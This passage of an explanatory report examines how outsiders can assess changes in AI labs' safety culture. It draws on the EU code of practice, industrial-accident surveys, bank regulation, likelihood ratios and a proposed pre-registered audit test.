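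The raters note that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Its draft framework, from February, had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded them in tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, dropped those limits. It also said that xAI "may" notify law enforcement of an imminent threat, whereas the draft had promised to do so immediately. Comparing two versions of a document can therefore reveal more than grading either one, although a company may weaken its public promises while improving its private practice.

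*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) examined whether such statements are linked to performance in business generally. Most of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index advertised values such as integrity and respect on their websites, but the advertised values had no detectable link with the companies' performance. The study also used surveys of employees at several hundred firms. Firms tended to perform better when their employees said that managers were honest and that their actions matched their words.

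Performance here is mostly financial, and employees may think better of their managers when the company is doing well. Still, the contrast is a reason to ask a lab's staff whether its managers keep their promises instead of judging the promises themselves. Guiso and colleagues also found that employees of publicly traded firms rated their managers' integrity lower than employees of private firms did.

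### What Europe's code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the companies that make the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Those that sign it promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and it gives seven examples of what would indicate one.

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
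- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about serious risks.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
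- The company tells its workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
- The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities about serious risks, if they have reasonable grounds for believing what they report.

Bank supervisors look for similar signs. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, lists tone from the top, accountability, effective challenge and incentives as indicators of a sound risk culture.

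A lab does not have to show all seven indicators, because they are only examples and the list ends in "and/or", so it can choose the ones on which it already does well. The code also sets no minimum survey score and no number of reports that counts as active use. The fifth indicator, on internal reports, is the most useful, because an assessor can follow a report through the company and see what happened to it.

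Other parts of the code may reveal more about culture than this list. Signatories must record their key decisions about serious risks and show the record to the EU's AI Office on request. The executive who monitors these risks should also not run research or product development. NASA lacked this separation when Mulloy was in charge of both the shuttle's boosters and the waivers for them.

Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Commission could not enforce the underlying rules until 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), so there is little evidence yet of how officials will judge a lab's risk culture.

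### The survey before the Snorre Alpha blowout

In November 2004, gas from a well blew out beneath Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. World Oil (2008) reports that the crew followed safety procedures by shutting down production and the main power, and that helicopters took most people off. About 35 stayed to regain control of the well. They broke several safety rules by restoring the power, and stopped the gas after several attempts to pump heavy drilling mud into the well.

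Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture the year before the blowout. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared their results with two investigations of the blowout to find out how well such a survey predicts trouble. He reports in a 2009 article on the same comparison that the survey's favourable picture of the platform differed dramatically from the findings of the investigators, who described widespread failures to follow procedures and poor assessment of risks.

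Both sources could be partly right. Workers may have truthfully said that they looked out for one another, while the people planning work on one well made dangerous decisions. The investigators also knew the outcome when they judged what had happened. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that investigators who explain an accident by its "culture" may stop looking for other causes too soon. One platform is enough to show that a good survey score cannot by itself rule out a serious problem, but not how often surveys miss one.

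Counting broken rules can also mislead. An auditor who did only that would have marked the crew down for actions they took while recovering the well, which probably saved the platform. She would also need to ask why they broke each rule and whether they tried to hide it.

Surveys sometimes detect danger. In late 2004, managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City hired consultants to survey and interview its workers. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 investigation report, workers described pressure to put production and budgets first, and many feared a catastrophe. In March 2005, before BP had dealt with the problems, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180.

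The Texas City consultants may have learned so much because they talked to workers at length as well as giving them a questionnaire. *A Paradigm Shift In Organisational Safety Culture Evaluation And Training* (Cram, 2015) reports that both academics and companies are concerned that questionnaires alone have significant flaws. An AI lab could reduce these flaws by having outsiders ask staff about recent events, as Zohar's students did when they telephoned factory workers. "What did your manager last say about an unfinished test?" is harder to answer with a slogan than "Does your manager care about safety?" Staff who fear dismissal may still give an answer that protects them, so the lab should never see who said what.

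### Why more reported errors can be good news

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units with nurses' views of their managers and colleagues. The units with better leadership had more recorded errors, though she had expected them to make fewer mistakes.

She suspected that nurses in those units were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the units' error rates, then observed and interviewed the staff. The units he judged most open tended to have the most recorded errors. If her explanation is right, a hospital that punished the units with the most recorded errors would have punished its best managers. But eight units are too few to establish a general rule, and some of the open ones may really have made more mistakes.

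Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti measured hidden injuries directly in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (2008). They studied 38 contractors on a large American construction site, where a shared insurance scheme recorded medical claims for injuries whether or not the contractor had entered them in its official log. The contractors logged about 3 injuries a year per 100 workers and left out another 11 that belonged in the log. Contractors with a poor safety climate left out 81% of the injuries they should have logged, compared with 47% for those with a good one.

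Suppose two contractors each have 100 injuries. At those rates, the one with the poor safety climate would report 19 and the one with the good climate would report 53, so official figures would make the better contractor look nearly three times as dangerous. Some studies linking safety climate to recorded injuries probably underestimated the link, because the workplaces with the worst climates reported the smallest share of their injuries.

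For an AI lab, a rise in internal reports after a reform could mean that staff trust the system more, or that more is going wrong. To tell which, an assessor needs a second count that staff do not control, like the insurance claims Probst and colleagues used. She could search the lab's test logs for skipped steps and work out what share staff had already reported. If she finds 40 and staff had reported 10, the share is 25%. If she finds 40 the next year and staff had reported 30, they have become much more willing to speak up, although they still skip as many steps. Reports would also have risen to 30 if the number of skipped steps had tripled and staff had still reported only 25% of them.

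A low count may also be accurate but measure the wrong danger. At Texas City, BP judged the refinery's safety by its rate of personal injuries, such as falls. The Chemical Safety Board found that the low rate gave a false picture of the risk of a major accident. BP had cut spending while old equipment deteriorated, and had passed up chances to replace the outdated vent stack from which flammable liquid escaped on the day of the explosion. Workers also signed off safety checks they had not done. An AI lab could make the same mistake by reporting how many employees had finished security training while nobody was watching the agents in its hacking tests.

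### How Australia's bank regulator decided that a bank had changed

In 2018 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, made Commonwealth Bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it fixed how it managed risk. The bank kept this money but could not use it as freely as before. In 2017 another agency had accused the bank of reporting more than 53,000 large cash transactions late. A panel appointed by APRA concluded in its *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018) that financial success had "dulled the senses" of the institution, and that its managers had become complacent about risks such as breaking the law or mistreating customers.

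The bank turned the panel's 35 recommendations into a plan with more than 150 milestones. Promontory, a consultancy acting as independent reviewer, examined the bank's evidence that it had completed them and reported to APRA every three months. APRA released half the capital in November 2020, when the work was going well, and the rest in 2022, after the bank had finished the plan and APRA was satisfied that the changes would last.

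This is a better model than a company's own announcement. The bank could not decide for itself that its problems were fixed, and the second half of the penalty gave it a reason to keep going after the first wave of reforms. But a milestone is usually a task, such as rewriting a procedure or training managers, and people can complete 150 tasks while thinking much as they did before. The bank also paid the reviewer, an arrangement that encouraged leniency among the auditors in Gujarat, although APRA had to approve the choice of reviewer. And the bank knew throughout that APRA was watching, so its conduct in those four years is weaker evidence of how it would behave unwatched.

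APRA's treatment of other banks shows how hard it is to reward honesty. It asked them to assess themselves against the panel's findings. In 2019 it made three of Australia's other large banks hold an extra A$500 million each, citing weaknesses that their self-assessments had revealed. The weaknesses may have justified the penalty, but a bank that had written a more flattering report might have escaped it, at least for a while. A regulator that wants AI labs to be candid should penalise weaknesses it discovers more heavily than those the labs disclose.

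In 2009, Norway's rail regulator gave the national rail administration permission to operate (a safety authorisation) for only three years, on condition that it improve its safety management and culture (Rolfsen, 2017, *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*). The administration hired an outside firm to assess its culture at the start, monitor the changes and assess it again a year and a half later. Without the first assessment, nobody could have told whether the culture had improved.

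### How much should each sign count?

Evidence that a lab's culture has improved is strong if it would be much more likely to appear in a lab that had improved than in one that had not. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, because it was equally likely either way.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab's culture has improved, or odds of 1 to 4. The lab then announces that internal safety reports have risen by half. She thinks this would happen in 60% of labs that had improved, but also in 40% of those that had not, because they might have hired more people, simplified the reporting form or had more accidents. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, so the probability rises only from 20% to about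 27%.

Now suppose that, instead of announcing a rise in reports, the lab reaches the planned date of a major release with a required safety test unfinished. A rival launches a similar model that week. The lab finishes the test anyway and releases its own model six weeks late. The outsider thinks 40% of improved labs would delay the release to finish the test, but only 5% of the others would. The ratio is 8, so the probability that the lab has improved rises to 67%.

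That ratio applies only if she had chosen the occasion beforehand. If the lab faced ten such decisions in the year and could publicise whichever made it look best, a lab that hadn't improved would still have about a 40% chance of having at least one good example, and an improved lab would almost certainly have one.

| Evidence (all numbers invented) | Chance if culture has improved | Chance if it has not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of improvement, starting from 20% |
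|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reports rise by half | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| The lab accepts a costly delay on an occasion chosen beforehand | 40% | 5% | 8 | 67% |
| The lab picks its best story from ten such occasions | 99% | 40% | 2.5 | 38% |

The last two rows describe the same behaviour by the lab and differ only in how the evidence is chosen. This is the main reason to settle on the measures before anyone knows the results.

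The ratio also falls if the lab had another reason for the delay. A buggy model, a shortage of computing power or the threat of a lawsuit could each make a careless lab wait. If such reasons meant that 20% of unimproved labs would have accepted the delay, the ratio would be only 2. OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model should count for less for this reason, because the pauses followed public incidents and the shelved model might also have disappointed customers.

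An outsider who hasn't seen a lab give something up for safety should count that against the lab only if it had an occasion to do so. A lab whose tests all finished early, and which had no close rival, has not shown what it would do under pressure. The outsider should not change her estimate of that lab's safety culture until it faces a real conflict between safety and its other goals.

### A test that a lab could fail

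Wasil and colleagues argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to prove they are keeping risks low, instead of leaving others to prove the danger. A lab that claims to have changed its culture could accept the same burden of proof and agree to be tested over two or three years.

Before its reforms begin, the lab and an outside assessor would publish the measures, the results they expect and the results that would count as failure. They would also agree that the assessor can publish the findings, whatever they are. If the lab later wanted to change a measure, it would have to explain why and keep reporting the old one.

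The assessor would then build a baseline from the year before the reforms. For each release, she would use the logs to count how many required tests the lab had completed and how long reviewers had spent on the results. Staff could not have changed their behaviour to suit an assessment they didn't know about. If the old logs were incomplete, she would say so, because better records alone can make a lab look worse after a reform. The lab could also introduce the reforms to its teams in random order, as in the Norwegian checklist trial.

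During the test, the assessor would make unannounced checks. If the lab ran 60 required safety tests a year, she might choose 12 at random, examine the logs, repeat part of the work and ask the reviewers what they had concluded. If staff were shortening one test in five, there would be only about a 7% chance that all 12 were complete, but if they were shortening one in twenty, the chance would be 54%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in twenty, she would need to examine about 59 tests and find nothing wrong, so she should combine results from several years before clearing the lab.

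She would also follow every written safety objection from the day someone raised it until the lab decided what to do. The share of objections that succeed is a poor target, since some are mistaken and managers could raise the share by accepting trivial ones. She should worry more about a large lab with no objections than about one with fifty. For each objection, she would check whether the person who replied had the power to delay the work and whether the reply addressed the danger. OpenAI executives reportedly answered two employees' warning about monitoring by talking about the release date, which would fail this check. A year later, she would compare the objectors' pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues.

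The most informative figure would be the difference in the share of required test steps completed in ordinary weeks and in the last week before a launch. If staff complete 97% in ordinary weeks and 75% in the last week, the 22-point gap shows how much more required testing the lab skips under a deadline. Because this compares the lab with itself, it matters less whether its tests are longer or harder than a rival's. The assessor could make the same comparison for the days after a competitor's release. If managers moved launch dates to leave time for testing, the gap would shrink, and that would be a real improvement even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

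Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as safety culture, in depth at intervals, with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Testing should also continue after the people who led the reforms have moved on. If Zohar is right about how much depends on supervisors, each new manager is a natural experiment, and team managers change often enough that a lab need not wait for its chief executive to leave. If a team's results stay as good for six months under a manager who played no part in the reforms, the new habit probably no longer depends on the people who introduced it.

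Any of the following results would count against the lab's claim.

- Survey scores rise, but the gap between ordinary weeks and launch weeks does not shrink.
- Staff report more problems, but they had reported no larger a share of the lapses that the assessor finds.
- Teams still waiting for the reforms improve as much as teams that have had them.
- People who object to a release get worse ratings than similar colleagues, or leave more often.
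- Managers overrule objections before a launch without answering them.
- The improvement disappears when a manager leaves or when the lab learns that the surprise checks have ended.
- The lab drops a measure, limits the assessor's access or delays her report after the results start to look bad.
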